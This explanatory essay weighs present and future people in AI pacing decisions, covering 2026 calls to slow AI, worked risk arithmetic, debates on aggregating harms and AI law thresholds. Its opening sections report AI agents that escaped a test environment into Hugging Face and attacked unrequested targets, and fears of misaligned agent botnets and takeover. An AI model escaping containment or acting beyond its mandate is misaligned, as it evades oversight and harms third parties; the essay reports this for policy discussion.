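# Weighing present and future people in AI governance: aggregation, population ethics and intergenerational justice

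## Whose interests are at stake when AI policy is set?

Decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) spread risks and benefits over very many people. A rule on testing new systems, or a choice about how soon to build a more capable one, may slightly harm each of a billion people, may affect some of them only in thirty years' time, and may even affect who is born. Moral philosophers and economists study how to weigh such interests under several headings. Aggregation means combining different people's interests, usually by adding them, so that many small gains or losses can outweigh a few large ones. Population ethics compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Theories of intergenerational justice concern what people living at one time owe to those who live later. Ministers and company boards take a position on these questions whenever they make a decision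 about the pace of AI, even if they have not read this literature, because any such decision gives these interests some weight, which may be zero.

### The calls to slow AI in 2026

In 2026 AI developers disagreed publicly about how fast AI should advance. In June Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued that the world would benefit from a way "to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A day earlier OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had argued that no single company should decide the pace and that democratic governments must set the rules. In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision) had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to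 help pace the automation of AI development, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).

Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, took the argument further in September. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had seen little sense in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI systems had begun to help build their own successors (recursive self-improvement) and because the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He wrote that if slowing down gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and they spent it on alignment (the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend), they could greatly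 reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He proposed outside evaluators with permanent access to each company, then common limits among companies in democracies, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian states.

The heads of rival companies backed him within days. Donald Trump rejected new controls and suggested that doubts about AI could benefit China, according to The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted at some length in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, saw the proposal as an attempt to hold China's AI back. An opinion column in The Blaze, *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026), warned that a slowdown may protect the companies that ask for it, because large firms absorb the costs of regulation more easily than newcomers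 do.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) described a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but repeated that developers should slow down. He outlined a US law with five elements, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company would wait 14 days before using it in research on better ones. OpenAI published its own statement the same day. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI asked for limits on how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human intelligence)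 may outstrip people, to be relaxed over time, and mentioned the "real competitive cost" of pausing work on its most capable models in September.

All this is small compared with an extra year or two, which was still only a proposal in early December. As UA.News reported in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during the six weeks, and the company had listed its shares eleven days before the essay appeared. Earlier in November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) had carried an outside group's claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supported several of Amodei's legislative proposals but judged the standard of safety that Anthropic holds up to the industry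 "woefully inadequate". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* goes further, with a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally, as its first option.

### Who gains and who loses from an extra year

If developers did wait a year, the clearest losers would be people who died during it of conditions that a more capable AI might have helped to cure. This concern is personal for Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the world's deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day. He argues that the old, the sick and the poor should, other things equal, prefer an early launch, while people who are young and comfortable lose less by waiting for better odds. Waiting would benefit the people whom a safer launch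 would spare, including the old and the sick who live to see it.

Companies also have a stake in market share, and states in national advantage. Under most of the theories discussed here, these interests count only through their effects on people. They still matter in practice, because a company can estimate what a month's delay would cost it and hire lobbyists accordingly. Interests that are diffuse or delayed, or that belong to people who do not yet exist, have no such ready advocate.

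An interest is diffuse when it is small for each person but large in total. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. A loss of 300 billion dollars, spread evenly over 8.2 billion people, would be about 37 dollars each. Hardly anyone would read a consultation paper over 37 dollars, let alone answer one. Real losses would fall unevenly, though, and some people could be badly harmed, for example if a hospital's systems failed at a critical moment.

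Delayed interests belong to particular people but are affected only later. The death of Amodei's father is a past example. A future example is a woman of forty who will develop Alzheimer's disease at seventy. It matters a great deal for her whether AI-assisted research produces a treatment in twenty-nine years or in thirty-one. She exists whichever way the decision on pace goes, and she can vote, but she has no way of knowing that the decision concerns her.

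Other people will exist only if certain policies are chosen. If a superintelligence killed everyone now alive, later generations would never exist, and nobody could identify a person among them who had lost anything. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett, 2023) observes that future people cannot argue for their own interests by taking part in politics or markets. Policies with less extreme effects raise a similar puzzle, because changing the pace of AI changes where people work and whom they meet, and so which children they have.

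### Well-being, expected value and existential risk

Comparing the harm from a delayed cure with the harm from a botnet, or either with extinction, requires a common measure. Philosophers generally use well-being, meaning how well a life goes for the person who lives it. They disagree about whether well-being consists in pleasure, in getting what one wants or in a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge, but most of the disputes about AI and future people arise whichever account is correct. Money is only a rough substitute, because 37 dollars does far more for a poor household than for a rich one.

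Once well-being has a scale, we can add it up across people. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online introduction to utilitarianism, starts with the claim that utilitarians agree we should promote the sum of well-being if the number of people who will ever exist is fixed. They disagree about choices that change how many people live. Critics of aggregation question adding up well-being even when the population is fixed, for instance when a great many losses of $37 would outweigh one person's life.

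When an option's outcome is uncertain, its expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives, the same as saving 100 people for certain. Many people would prefer the certainty, and a theory can include that preference. Schmidt and Barrett, for example, use "expected" effects in a broad sense that allows for risk aversion and for ignoring very small probabilities.

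Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss could come from a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or from an AI takeover that leaves people alive but permanently powerless. Schmidt and Barrett avoid the term because they find the line between such a catastrophe and a merely worse course of history too blurred to be useful. Extinction is more clearly defined, and the worked example that follows considers only extinction.

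### The delay example

All the numbers in this example are assumed. The population and the death rate are close to the real ones, but the two risk figures are round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy and are not forecasts.

In a hypothetical case, 8.2 billion people are alive and developers can launch a superintelligence either now or in a year. Launching now carries a 10% risk that everyone dies, but a successful launch ends death from age and disease. A year of further safety work would cut the risk to 9%, but 62 million people would die during that year, at Bostrom's rate of 170,000 a day.

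| | Launch now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive who live to see the launch | 8,200 million | 8,138 million |
| Chance that the launch succeeds | 90% | 91% |
| Expected survivors | 7,380 million | 7,406 million |

Waiting a year produces about 26 million more expected survivors than launching immediately. Of the 62 million people who die during that year, nine in ten would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting means about 56 million fewer expected survivors among them. Each of the other 8,138 million people becomes one percentage point more likely to survive, which adds about 81 million expected survivors. Waiting therefore slightly improves the chances of almost everyone but takes away a nine-in-ten chance of survival from a comparatively small group.

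Delaying the launch by a year breaks even with launching now if the delay lowers the risk from 10% to about 9.31%, a reduction of about 0.69 percentage points. The break-even reduction is (1 − p) × d / (1 − d), where p is the risk of launching now and d is the share of people who die during the wait, here about 0.76%. The more dangerous the launch, the smaller the reduction needed to justify a delay. At a starting risk of 50%, a year's delay needs to lower the risk by only 0.38 points, because half of the people who die waiting would have died in the launch anyway. Shorter delays also need smaller reductions. If a six-week delay held back the launch itself, about 7 million people would die during it, and the break-even reduction would be roughly 0.08 points.

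The risk of dying varies from person to person, however, and with these numbers waiting improves someone's chance of survival only if their own risk of death in the coming year is below about 1.1%. Bostrom gives an annual rate of 0.05 to 0.08% for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, so waiting clearly improves their chances. For a patient with a one-in-five chance of dying within the year, waiting lowers the chance of survival from 90% to about 73%. The total of 26 million does not show this conflict, and a theory that forbids trading one person's large loss against other people's small gains may rule out using the total at all.

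The count of deaths during the wait is slightly too high, because some of the 170,000 people die in accidents or by violence, which a cure for ageing would not prevent. It is also optimistic to assume that deaths from disease would stop on the day of the launch. New treatments take time to spread, but that would be true after a later launch too, so a year's delay would still lead to about a year's worth of additional deaths.

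The one-point reduction in risk is much less certain. Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of dice with fixed odds of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. The example only partly meets this objection, since it lets the risk change over time but simply assumes that it falls. Bostrom lists ways a pause could backfire: work may move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states, or computer hardware may keep improving, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. A badly run pause could leave the risk at 10% or raise it, and 62 million people would have died that year with no reduction in risk.

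A head count also measures only survival. It omits how long and how well the survivors live, which Bostrom's own timing models measure, and does not address whether a benefit in the distant future should count for less than one today. It leaves out children born during the year of waiting and the later generations that extinction would prevent, although on some theories of population those later generations would outweigh everyone in the table. It also counts every launch that leaves people alive as a success, even if a handful of companies or officials then hold power that nobody can take back.

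Even a complete tally would show only which option is better, not what a company or a government ought to do. Schmidt and Barrett set out two ways of getting from one to the other. Doing the most good might be an overriding duty, or promoting the good might be a weighty duty that other duties can still defeat. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, accused the AI companies of "gambling with our lives". A larger figure in the right-hand column would not resolve his objection, because someone who thought that launching now had the better expected result could still deny that a private firm may impose a one-in-ten risk of death on billions of people who never agreed to it. A dying patient could likewise accept that waiting saves 26 million people in expectation and still ask what entitles a government to withhold the treatment.

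## Can small harms to many outweigh a great harm to a few?

Many people find it hard to believe that enough $37 losses, like those in the botnet example, could outweigh a person's life. Since the 1970s, philosophers have debated whether it is a mistake to add up such losses and what the alternative could be. In their standard cases, everyone knows who will lose what, which leaves the complications of risk for later.

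### The drug, the transmitter room and the late train

Suppose someone owns a supply of a life-saving drug and six strangers will die without it. One of them, David, needs all of it, while each of the other five needs only a fifth. Most people think the owner should save the five. Taurek (1977) argued in *Should the Numbers Count?* that the owner has no duty to do so. If the drug belonged to David, he would wrong nobody by taking it himself. Taurek thought that a friend of David's who owned the drug could likewise give it to him, and that a duty to save the five would not lapse just because the owner liked David. In his view, an owner with no ties to any of the six could toss a coin to give each of them an even chance, and he would do so himself even if fifty people stood to die on one side.

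Taurek has David respond to the claim that five deaths are worse than one by asking, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five loses one life, as David would, and nobody loses five. Taurek held the same about pain, since minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone, however many people have them. He admitted that he would count objects when deciding what to save from a fire, because five valuable things are worth more to their owner than one. But a person's loss mattered to him because of what it means to that person.

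Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, focused on Taurek's step from what a person may do for himself to what others may do for him. Suppose a bystander can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. Taurek thought that the second stranger could permissibly save his own arm instead of the first stranger's life, and that the bystander could therefore save it for him. Parfit asked whether some difference between the bystander and the second stranger might block this inference. An obvious candidate is that only the second stranger would be giving up an arm to save the life. If morality allows people to give some priority to themselves, it does not automatically allow a bystander who loses nothing to give them the same priority.

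In Taurek's drug case the people on both sides face the same loss, but the losses are very unequal in a case from T. M. Scanlon's book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones is pinned under equipment in the transmitter room of a television station, suffering painful electric shocks, and rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match that millions are watching. Under Scanlon's theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In the theory's original form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people may object to a principle only because of what it means for themselves or for some other single person. Jones can object to the shocks, while each viewer can object only to missing part of a match and may not add the other viewers' disappointment to his own. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), Scanlon concedes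 that his formulation has "some serious problems", including that it may demand more of people than seems right, but he still defends the underlying idea of justifiability to others.

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, weighs a life against an even smaller loss to prepare for an argument about the far future. In her case, Late Train, a bystander can pull a lever to stop a huge driverless train before it runs over an unconscious man, but stopping it will make every passenger somewhat late. Curran thinks the bystander must pull the lever however many passengers there are. She assumes the delay has no serious knock-on effects. If a few passengers would miss urgent medical treatment, the bystander would be weighing their deaths against the man's, and the case would no longer test whether many minor delays can together outweigh a death.

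Someone who agrees with Curran about the lever can explain the verdict by saying that no amount of lateness could make an outcome worse than one in which the man dies. Another explanation is that the lateness might be worse in total but would still not justify letting him die. Curran defends the second explanation, which concerns what people ought to do and leaves open how good or bad outcomes are.

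### Separate lives and respect

One reason not to add up harms across people is that they lead separate lives. A commuter choosing between a thousand delays and a broken leg can add up the delays because she would live through all of them, but when a thousand passengers are each delayed once, nobody lives through the total. Curran traces this objection to John Rawls and Robert Nozick, who both complained that utilitarians treat a population as if it were one large person.

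The objection applies to grief as well as death. Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, supposes that David and each of the five other people in the drug case have ten relatives who would grieve for them. On Taurek's view, the five's fifty mourners still give no reason to favour the five, because none of them would suffer more than any one of David's relatives would.

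But the fact that nobody suffers the total is a weaker objection to adding up harms than it seems. A lifeguard may steer toward five drowning swimmers rather than a smaller group because each swimmer has a reason to want her help, and she can act on more of those reasons by going that way. Her reasoning doesn't require anyone to suffer the combined harm.

Another reason for refusing to add up harms across people is respect for the person with most to lose. On this argument, which Curran credits to Frances Kamm, weighing a man's life against people's lateness fails to take seriously what is at stake for him. Defenders of the argument disagree about whether respect forbids the bystander even to think about the passengers or only forbids her to count their lateness as a reason for leaving him on the track. Either way, a doctor would hardly insult a dying man by hesitating to treat him because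 the same money could keep ten thousand people from paralysis. So respect supports a ban on adding trivial harms, whereas the separateness of persons, if it justified any ban, would seem to rule out adding harms of any kind.

### Three ways to decide

Under full aggregation, a decision-maker estimates the strength of each person's claim, adds up the claims that each option would satisfy and chooses the option with the largest sum. Utilitarians measure the strength of a claim by the person's gain in well-being. Prioritarians give extra weight to people who are badly off, but that extra weight is finite, so preventing enough headaches can still outweigh saving a life.

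In pairwise comparison, the decision-maker considers each person's position in turn, compares that person's claim with every competing claim, one at a time, and satisfies the strongest claim without adding any together. In Late Train, the man's claim is stronger than each passenger's, so the number of passengers does not matter. This differs from Taurek's position, since he expressly declined to argue that one must spare whoever faces the greatest pain.

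Partial aggregation allows some adding. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, proposed the best-known version, which he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. It has five steps:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim.
2. Claims compete if the decision-maker cannot satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off the person would otherwise be.
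4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
5. The decision-maker adds up the relevant claims, weighted by strength, and chooses the option that satisfies the greatest sum.

The result depends on the fourth step, for which Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, gives a test. The person with the weaker claim is imagined facing a single stranger who has the strongest one. He has as much concern for himself as morality permits and as little for the stranger as it requires. If he could then put his own claim first, that claim is relevant. For example, a man may spend his own money to avoid paraplegia even if it could have cured a stranger's fatal illness, so paraplegia is relevant to death. It would be wrong to let the stranger die in order to spend the money on avoiding a headache, so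 headaches are not relevant to death.

The test builds on Kamm's argument that each of us has a duty to bear a sore throat to save a life, and that no number of losses which people have a duty to bear can together outweigh that life. Voorhoeve, in *Why sore throats don’t aggregate against a life, but arms do*, explains this as a kind of unanimity. If we consider each sore-throat sufferer's position in turn, allowing for the self-concern that morality permits, each would give the dying person priority.

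The three rules give different answers in one of Voorhoeve's examples. A health service must choose between saving one person from death, a thousand people from paraplegia or a billion people from losing a finger. Voorhoeve assumes that losing a finger is relevant to paraplegia but not to death. The strengths in the table are invented for illustration.

| | Prevent 1 death | Prevent 1,000 cases of paraplegia | Save 1 billion fingers |
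|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of each claim | 100 | 40 | 0.1 |
| Sum of all claims | 100 | 40,000 | 100 million |
| Relevant when a life is at stake? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sum of relevant claims | 100 | 40,000 | 0 |

Under full aggregation, the health service should save the fingers, while under pairwise comparison it should save the one life. Under partial aggregation, it should prevent the paraplegia, even if a trillion fingers were at stake, because this approach leaves the fingers out of the sum.

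### Testing the rules

Pairwise comparison runs into trouble when claims are equal. Suppose five swimmers are about to drown on one rock and one on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock. Each swimmer has the same complaint about being left, and none of the five can add the other four deaths to her own complaint. Some contractualists accept that the lifeguard should toss a coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reply on behalf of those who do not. It argues that a coin toss is fair between one swimmer and one other, but a lifeguard who still tosses the coin when four more people are on the first rock treats each of the four as if she were not there. The equal claims should therefore cancel out, and the claims of the remaining four should decide the choice in favor of the larger group.

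This reply does not help when the claims are slightly unequal. In an example based on Parfit's work, either one person will suffer agony for a hundred years, or a million people will each suffer it for a hundred years less a day. Strict pairwise comparison favours the one person, because nobody in the million has as strong a complaint. A contractualist can accept that result, or argue that the strength of a complaint need not exactly match the size of the loss. Most people will think it wrong to impose nearly a century of agony on each of a million people to spare one person agony that lasts a day longer. Either form of aggregation avoids this result, since a claim that falls one day short is plainly relevant.

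The main evidence against full aggregation is how people judge cases such as Late Train. Voorhoeve cites an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophers' mailing list. About 64% thought that preventing enough cases of paraplegia could take priority over saving a young adult's life, but that preventing any number of headaches could not. Another 31% thought neither could, and only 4% thought both could, as full aggregation requires. Voorhoeve warns that people interested in this question were probably overrepresented. He also cites the public outrage in Oregon after officials in 1990 ranked treatments for Medicaid, the public health programme for the poor, by cost-effectiveness and recommended capping teeth ahead of treating terminal appendicitis.

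These reactions show what people believe, but the belief may not survive scrutiny. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues that it does not, using a spectrum argument. A mild ankle sprain is worse than a mild headache, but it would be absurd to say that one sprain is worse than billions of headaches. A broken ankle is worse than a sprain, but not worse than every possible number of sprains. The same seems true at each step up the scale, through some terrible mutilation slightly less bad than death, to death itself. Suppose "worse than" is transitive (if one harm is worse than another, it is also worse than anything less bad than that other harm). Enough mutilations are worse than one death, enough of some slightly lesser harm are worse than those mutilations, and so on down to headaches. Some finite number of headaches must then be worse than a death.

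Someone who rejects this conclusion has to break the chain or give up transitivity. The most likely place to break it is at the top, since death may be unlike any other misfortune. Norcross replies that one death would then be worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. To show what giving up transitivity involves, he imagines a runaway trolley whose driver can cause one death, a million broken legs or ten billion headaches. If the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches and the headaches are better than the death, then every option is worse than one of the others.

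An example from Warren Quinn may make intransitivity look less strange. A man wears a device that can pass a current through his body at a thousand increasing settings. He is offered $10,000 each time he moves up a setting, and he always accepts because he can never feel the difference between one setting and the next. At the top he is in such pain that he would give back all the money to return to zero. Norcross answers that some of the increases must have made him worse off, even if he could not detect it at the time, since he is screaming at the top setting and was silent at the bottom.

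The spectrum argument is a weaker objection to Voorhoeve's rule than to the claim that a death is worse than any number of headaches. Norcross addresses consequentialists, who hold that whether an act is right depends on how good its outcome is. Those who share Curran's position can accept every step in Norcross's chain and still refuse to let a man die to cure headaches. Norcross also cannot easily rebuild the chain from judgments about what to do, because relevance does not carry over from one link to the next. In the health service case, a finger is relevant to paraplegia and paraplegia to death, but a finger is not relevant to death.

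That answer makes the right choice depend on whether the health service could save a patient whom it will not save in either case. With all three options open, it should prevent the thousand cases of paraplegia. If it discovers that it cannot save the dying patient, it should save the billion fingers instead, because no remaining harm is so much worse than losing a finger that it rules out saving fingers. Norcross, Parfit and John Halstead all pressed this objection. It is hard to see why an official should take the trouble to find out whether a patient can be saved when she already knows that she will not save him, or how respect for him can be a reason to help somebody else.

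Voorhoeve replies that ordinary morality has the same structure. Suppose you have a spare room and the government asks for volunteers to house asylum seekers. Taking someone in would be generous but is not a duty, and you decide to keep your privacy. Then an old acquaintance, whom you once promised a long stay, asks to come. You may not refuse him just to keep your privacy, but you may refuse him to house an asylum seeker instead. His request changes what you are allowed to do, even if you never grant it.

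The comparison shows that an option nobody takes can affect which of the others are permissible. It is less clear that a dying patient's claim works like a promise, and in the health service case a billion people lose a finger because of that claim. Unlike the spare room, the health service case also raises a practical difficulty, because an agency that decides between projects in separate meetings may reach different results from one that puts them all on a single list. Whoever draws up the agenda could therefore steer the outcome.

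### How AI law already adds up harms

Legislators have had to settle how many people a harm must reach before special duties apply. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, covers developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on such a model will materially contribute to either of two results. One is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The other is more than one billion dollars in damage to property or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident, in which the model does at least one of the following:

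- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 used the term "critical harm". Its threshold was at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least one billion dollars in damages, and the harm did not have to come from a single incident. Later amendments adopted California's term, "catastrophic risk", and its threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than one billion dollars in damages, from a single incident.

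The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without setting a minimum number of victims. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models and able to spread at scale along the value chain, the series of businesses that build on a model. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The act's numerical test is based on computing power, and presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

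The American definitions combine methods that philosophers treat separately. Only deaths and serious injuries count towards the figure of 50, which resembles partial aggregation. But a serious injury counts as much as a death, whereas Voorhoeve would give stronger claims more weight. The property test is closer to full aggregation because it sets no minimum loss per person. About 27 million property losses of 37 dollars each would be enough if they came from one incident of a listed kind. Harm counted under one test does not count towards the other, so an incident that killed 40 people and destroyed 900 million dollars' worth of property would meet neither condition.

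The definition of catastrophic risk mainly determines which dangers the largest developers must assess and describe in their published safety frameworks. It does not mean that developers should sacrifice a few people for the sake of many. Smaller harms can still trigger other duties. In California, a developer must report a loss of control over a frontier model that kills or injures even one person, and the European definition of a "serious incident" includes a single death.

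Many harms still fall outside the American thresholds. Sixty deaths in sixty separate incidents do not count as one catastrophe. Losing a job, a fair hearing or a reliable source of news does not count either, because none of these is a death, a serious injury or a loss of property. In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) offers a framework for such cases that distinguishes harm to an individual, harm to the members of a group and harm to society, meaning damage to shared interests such as equality, democracy and the rule of law. Someone who uses AI to manipulate voters may barely affect any one of them, and few would notice, let alone sue, but the election may still be less free. In Smuha's view, the damage to society goes beyond the sum of individual losses.

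Taurek would presumably ask for whom it is worse. Part of the answer may be that shared institutions protect people who do not yet know they will need them. Weaker courts do little harm to most citizens this year, but a wrongly accused person could lose his freedom because of them. Voorhoeve makes a similar point about medicine in reply to Daniel Hausman, who had objected that public health systems do treat minor ailments. An untreated cold occasionally turns into a life-threatening lung infection, and in a large population this will certainly happen to some people. Treating colds therefore satisfies some very strong claims. If all societal harm worked this way, a critic of aggregation could take it seriously without adding up trivial losses. Smuha's claim is stronger, because she thinks something of value is lost even before any identifiable person suffers badly.

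She proposes borrowing from environmental law, where regulators have long dealt with gradual, widely shared damage. Her suggestions include impact assessments open to public comment, independent monitoring of AI's effects on society, and rights to information and access to the courts for citizens who cannot show that they were harmed themselves. The European definition of systemic risk could already cover some of these concerns, since it mentions society as a whole and does not require a single incident. But it applies only to risks from the most capable general-purpose models, so a biased hiring tool built on a simple model falls under the act's separate rules for high-risk systems.

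There are still good reasons to have thresholds. A developer can plan for scenarios that the law describes precisely, and a regulator with a small staff can concentrate on irreversible harms. Investigators can also trace a single incident to a particular model far more easily than a slow decline in public trust. A partial aggregator might add that when staff time is short, preventing deaths should not have to compete with sparing millions an annoyance.

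This last argument does not justify ignoring the annoyance. Voorhoeve's rule excludes a small claim only while a much stronger one competes with it, whereas a fixed legal threshold always excludes it. Consumer, employment and data protection authorities usually have their own budgets and staff, so addressing diffuse harms need not take resources from preventing catastrophes. A threshold of 50 people is easiest to defend where such authorities handle the harms that fall below it. It is harder to defend for gradual damage to elections and public debate, which often no authority has both the task and the power to address.

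## How should tiny changes in many people's risks be counted?

The bystander in Late Train knows who will die and who will be late. Regulators who set safety standards for AI models rarely know this. They may have reason to think that a stricter standard would slightly lower everyone's chance of dying, without knowing whose life, if anyone's, it would save. A theory that compares people's claims then needs an account of how strong a claim to a small reduction in risk is, and that account can determine whether the stricter standard is justified.

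### Prospects and outcomes

Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), gives an example in which one million people are at risk of a fatal disease. Exactly one will die without treatment, but no test can show who. A pill would remove the risk but make everyone who takes it feel sick. For each person, the nausea is worse than a one-in-a-million risk of death, though far better than dying.

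From the ex ante perspective, a decision-maker judges the pill by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. A million people have a small complaint against the pill, and nobody has a claim to it. From the ex post perspective, she judges it by how people fare in the possible outcomes. Without the pill somebody dies, and that person's complaint is much stronger than anyone's complaint about nausea.

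Curran attributes the difference to how we identify people. Ex ante, we use a name or a number, which refers to the same person whatever happens. Ex post, we use a description such as "the person who would die without treatment", which may fit Ann in one outcome and Bob in another. Utilitarians can ignore the distinction, because total expected well-being is the same either way. It matters to people who refuse to add claims together, or who add only some of them.

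The best-known defence of the ex ante perspective among contractualists comes from Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's main example before criticising it. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 children will die.
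- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed but is certain to fail in 1,000 others, whom doctors can already identify by a genetic trait.

On the ex post view, Vaccine 1 is better than Vaccines 2 and 3, which are equivalent because about 1,000 children die under each. Frick prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3. He asks what a doctor would choose for a single child, Ann, if only her interests mattered. Suppose a life in full health is worth 10, a life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 gives Ann an expected value of 8, and Vaccine 2 gives her 9.99. The same is true for every other child, so doctors who used Vaccine 2 could truthfully tell each family, including the bereaved ones, that they had chosen what was best for that child on the evidence they had. If they used Vaccine 3, they could not say anything like that to the families of the 1,000 identifiable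 children. Scanlon originally held the ex post view, but has since changed his position and credited Frick's work.

### Ten patients or AI research

Curran applies both perspectives to a philanthropist called Arthur, who can either pay for ten patients' treatment or fund AI security research. The patients will almost certainly live with treatment and will certainly die without it. The research would benefit a country of 100 million people who face a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe within their lifetimes. Arthur's donation would halve that risk to five in ten million, reducing expected deaths from 100 to 50. The research therefore saves 40 more lives in expectation than the treatment does.

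The case is a small-scale version of the longtermist argument that even slight improvements in future people's prospects are enormously valuable because there are so many of them. Curran grants that future people have the same kind of claims as people alive today, but she argues that their claims are weak. People now have so little control over the distant future that they can change any one future person's chances only very slightly.

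If Arthur judges by prospects and never adds claims together, he must treat the patients. Each patient stands to gain nearly a whole life, while each citizen gains a one-in-two-million chance of a whole life.

Partial aggregation would help the citizens only if their claims were relevant to the patients' claims. Curran adapts Voorhoeve's test, under which a smaller claim is relevant only if the person who has it could permissibly put it ahead of the larger one. In her example, Harry sees a child choking on a sweet on the far side of a road with poor visibility. If he crosses, there is a very small risk that a car will appear and kill him. Most people think he must cross anyway. Tiny risks of death are therefore irrelevant to a near-certain death, so partial aggregation also favours the ten patients. Curran notes that some people react differently when the case involves entering a low-risk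 death lottery, but she gives more weight to judgments about everyday situations.

Curran accepts that the ex post perspective would count fifty prevented deaths in favour of the research if each citizen ran a separate risk, as with an ordinary disease. But an AI catastrophe of this kind kills everyone in the country or nobody, so there is no possible outcome in which Arthur saves fifty people. His donation changes the probability of the catastrophe by only 0.00005%, so he has to weigh 100 million complaints of death, each discounted by 99.99995%. Compared one at a time with the patients' complaints, these are negligible.

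She thinks adding them up would raise the same worries that make people sceptical of aggregation. Arthur could not tell the ten patients that he was letting them die to save fifty others, because he is almost certain that his donation will save nobody. All four combinations (ex ante or ex post, each with no aggregation or some) therefore favour the patients.

Kacper Kowalczyk suggested to Curran that Arthur could avoid the problem by first asking whether the citizens' deaths are relevant to the patients' deaths, which they obviously are, and applying the discount only afterwards. The 100 million discounted complaints would then add up to the equivalent of fifty deaths. Curran replies with the example of a new flight path that would save many passengers time but expose the one inhabitant of a remote island to a tiny risk of a plane falling on him. If relevance depended on the undiscounted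 harm, the passengers' convenience could never count against his death, and the flight path would be impermissible however small the risk.

This is a good reason to discount first in the island case. But it commits Curran to saying that Arthur may have to fund research against a danger that would kill scattered individuals, and must not fund equally effective research against one that would kill everybody at once. She accepts this because she thinks an expected number of lives matters only when it reflects what we can reasonably expect to happen. Many people who worry about catastrophes will think she has the priorities backwards. Curran does not think her argument refutes longtermism. A plausible theory should require saving the man on the track and at least permit work on catastrophic risks, and she suspects that no consistent theory can do both.

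### Two neighbouring arguments

Heikkinen (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, using examples of two donors. Lisa can pay for one life-saving treatment or set up a foundation that will treat minor ailments in at least a million people over several centuries. Sarah can give a million dollars to GiveDirectly, which would give cash to about a thousand very poor households, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does fundamental research on AI. The gift to MIRI has a tiny chance of greatly benefiting an enormous number of future people. Lisa's case involves almost no uncertainty, so it shows that future people's claims can be weak simply because each person would benefit only a little.

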